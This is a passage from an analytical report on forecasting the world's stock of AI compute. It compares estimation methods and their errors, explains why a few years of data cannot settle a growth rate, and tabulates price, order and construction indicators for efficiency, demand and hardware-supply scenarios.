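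A single new chip generation can also distort a trend. The 4.6x growth in capacity for agents comes from an Epoch AI index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, each with about 262,000 tokens of saved text. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade press report, Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200, but the upcoming Rubin chip scores only about 2.2 times as high as the GB300. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much of this capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth is already slowing. The index also measures potential capacity, and in a test with a large open model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the calculated speed.

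**Modelling the slowest input** shows which factories limit production. Dean expected the limits to be packaging and memory, and Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that they had been in 2025, while processors were in adequate supply. The method was less accurate about the pace of growth, since makers added 18% more H100e than Dean expected. It usually fails when suppliers expand beyond their announced plans, or when customers stop ordering and the slowest input no longer limits production.

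**Working down from spending** uses the best data available, because companies have to report their revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* checks this approach by dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices. This gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips sold outside China by October 2025, compared with Jensen Huang's figure of 3 million. For the earlier Hopper generation, it gives 4.3 million against 4 million. The total number of chips is off by only 2%, but Blackwells are much faster than Hoppers, so the model may be about 0.9 million H100e short, or 5% of the world total. The method fails badly when prices move. Dividing Goldman's $1.019 trillion by the $24,000 per H100e in Dean's forecast would give 42 million H100e for 2026, about 1.5 times as many as makers are likely to sell.

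**Counting sites from satellite images** reveals construction and delays that companies have not disclosed. The IEA's survey of 93 large sites is the broadest example. The method's main weakness is incomplete coverage. A similar Epoch AI dataset covered 5.2 million H100e at the end of March 2026, or 26% of the world's capacity, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. *Largest AI Data Center* also finds that the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, but about half of that trend, which runs from August 2024 to April 2028, consists of sites that developers still have to finish.

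Random sampling of inputs, which Epoch AI uses for most of its chip counts, shows which estimates are reliable. But it covers only the errors that the researchers thought of, so it could not have revealed Epoch's double count of Oracle's Nvidia chips. Shared errors are another problem because they don't cancel out when estimates are added. If ten chip lines of equal size each have an independent error of 50%, the error in their sum is only about 16%, but it stays at 50% if all ten depend on the same wrong assumption about prices.

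Sensitivity cases show which assumptions matter most, but they stay close together for years, so early data rarely rule any of them out. In the IEA's April 2025 projections, data centre electricity use grows about 15% a year to 2030 in the Base Case and 20% a year in the Lift-Off case. Actual growth in 2025 was 17%, about halfway between the two. The cases also have no probabilities assigned to them, and readers tend to treat the middle one as a forecast.

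Expert surveys can cover questions that have no data, such as how much companies will be willing to spend on a single training run. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared answers from a forecasting tournament with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when enough compute for transformative AI would become affordable. Such a comparison shows which inputs people disagree about. But the participants answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in a year. Surveys tend to reflect what informed people already believe, so they are most likely to be wrong just before a trend breaks.

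A demand-based estimate can provide a cross-check on supply-side counts, though agreement may mean little. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China's AI workloads require 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as a colleague's supply-side count of 2.7 million. But the demand estimate assumes that 20% of the chips are in use at any moment, and the plausible range of 10 to 30% would put the result between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

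### Why a few years of data cannot settle a growth rate

In May 2026 Epoch AI declined to draw stable trendlines for compute, partly because Nvidia's AI sales had jumped in 2023 before settling at about 70% growth a year. Its later estimates depend heavily on the starting year, with compute additions growing 3.3x a year since 2022 but about 2.5x a year since 2024.

Measurement error makes this harder. Suppose that each year's count of new chips could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, like most of Epoch's estimates for single chip lines, and that the errors in different years are independent. The ratio of two counts could then be wrong by a factor of about 1.8. If measured growth between two consecutive years were 2.5x, true growth could be anywhere from 1.4x to 4.4x. If the same annual rate were measured over three years, the true rate would lie between about 2.1x and 3x. Projecting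 those two rates forward for another three years still gives totals that differ threefold. In practice, Epoch's errors are partly shared between years and so partly cancel, but the growth rate itself can also change, and past data can't rule that out.

It is possible to estimate how long two forecasts must run before the data can separate them. If the stock grows by *g*₁ a year on one path and *g*₂ on the other, and a count could be wrong by a factor of *m*, then

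*years needed = ln(m) ÷ ln(g₁ ÷ g₂)*

With *m* at 1.5, paths growing 3x and 2.25x a year take 1.4 years to separate, and paths growing 2.25x and 1.5x a year take one year. Delivering and counting the chips then adds several months. Allowing for one unusual year, a forecaster looking only at the stock would need to wait until 2028 to choose between these paths with reasonable confidence.

### Indicators for the three scenarios

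Prices, orders and construction can distinguish the scenarios sooner than the stock of compute can. The table shows the readings to expect if only one of efficiency, demand or hardware supply departs from current expectations.

| Indicator | Faster efficiency gains | Slower growth in demand | Faster hardware expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour | Falls for old chips if new chips improve faster; could go either way if software does | Falls within months | Holds up or rises until new factories open around 2028, then falls |
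| Memory contract prices | Little change, unless models need less memory | Fall once buyers cut orders | Rise first, then fall from about 2028 |
| Order cancellations | Few, though buyers may switch to newer chips | Rise, starting with leases | Few, and contracts get longer |
| Chip use rates | Fall if rebound is weak | Fall | Stay high until capacity overtakes demand |
| EUV shipments | No change for years | No change for a year or more, then below plan | More than 85 machines in 2027 or 110 in 2028 |
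| Token volumes | Grow much faster than spending | Growth slows, and so does spending | Grow faster where customers were rationed |
| Large AI sites completed | Close to plan | Close to plan for a year or more, then stall | Well above 12 GW a year |

The latest readings are of uneven quality:

| Indicator | Latest reading | Scenarios it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour | Down 10% for B300 and GB300 contracts in November 2026, after large rises since January | Slower demand from better chips |
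| Memory contract prices | Four to five times their level a year earlier, first quarter of 2026 | Slower demand from models that need less memory |
| Order cancellations | Anthropic reportedly chose not to renew a lease on 50,000 H200s, late 2026 | Faster efficiency from faster expansion |
| Chip use rates | No regular public series; ChinaTalk assumes 40–70% for chips running models in China | Any of the three, once capacity is ahead of demand |
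| EUV shipments | 17 machines in the third quarter of 2026 | Faster efficiency from slower demand, for a year or more |
| Token volumes | 22 billion a minute on Google's API in the second quarter of 2026, up 1.4x in a quarter | Faster efficiency from faster expansion |
| Large AI sites completed | 17 GW at 93 sites in September 2026 | Faster efficiency from slower demand, for a year or more |

Rents and token volumes are much more informative together than apart. If both fall or stall, demand has slowed. If rents fall while token volumes keep growing quickly, chips have become more productive or more plentiful. Chip sales well above trend would then point to faster supply growth, and sales on trend to efficiency gains.

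The readings for late 2026 still fit more than one scenario. Rents slipped in November and spending by AI customers had stalled, which could mean demand was slowing. But capacity for agents had just grown 4.6x in a year, so supply may instead have caught up with customers who had been waiting. Google's token count for the fourth quarter would help distinguish these explanations. Another rise of 1.4x would suggest supply caught up, whereas a rise of 1.1x or less alongside falling rents would be good evidence of weaker demand.

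Supply indicators are less useful for this purpose. Haubert reports that Enverus has proposed five signals for investors to track every quarter, including orders for EUV machines and the use of packaging lines. These would show a faster hardware expansion early, because a machine ordered today affects chip output at least two years later, but they would be slow to show a fall in demand. ASML's customers are already trying to reserve machines for 2030 and would probably give up their places only after their own customers had cancelled.
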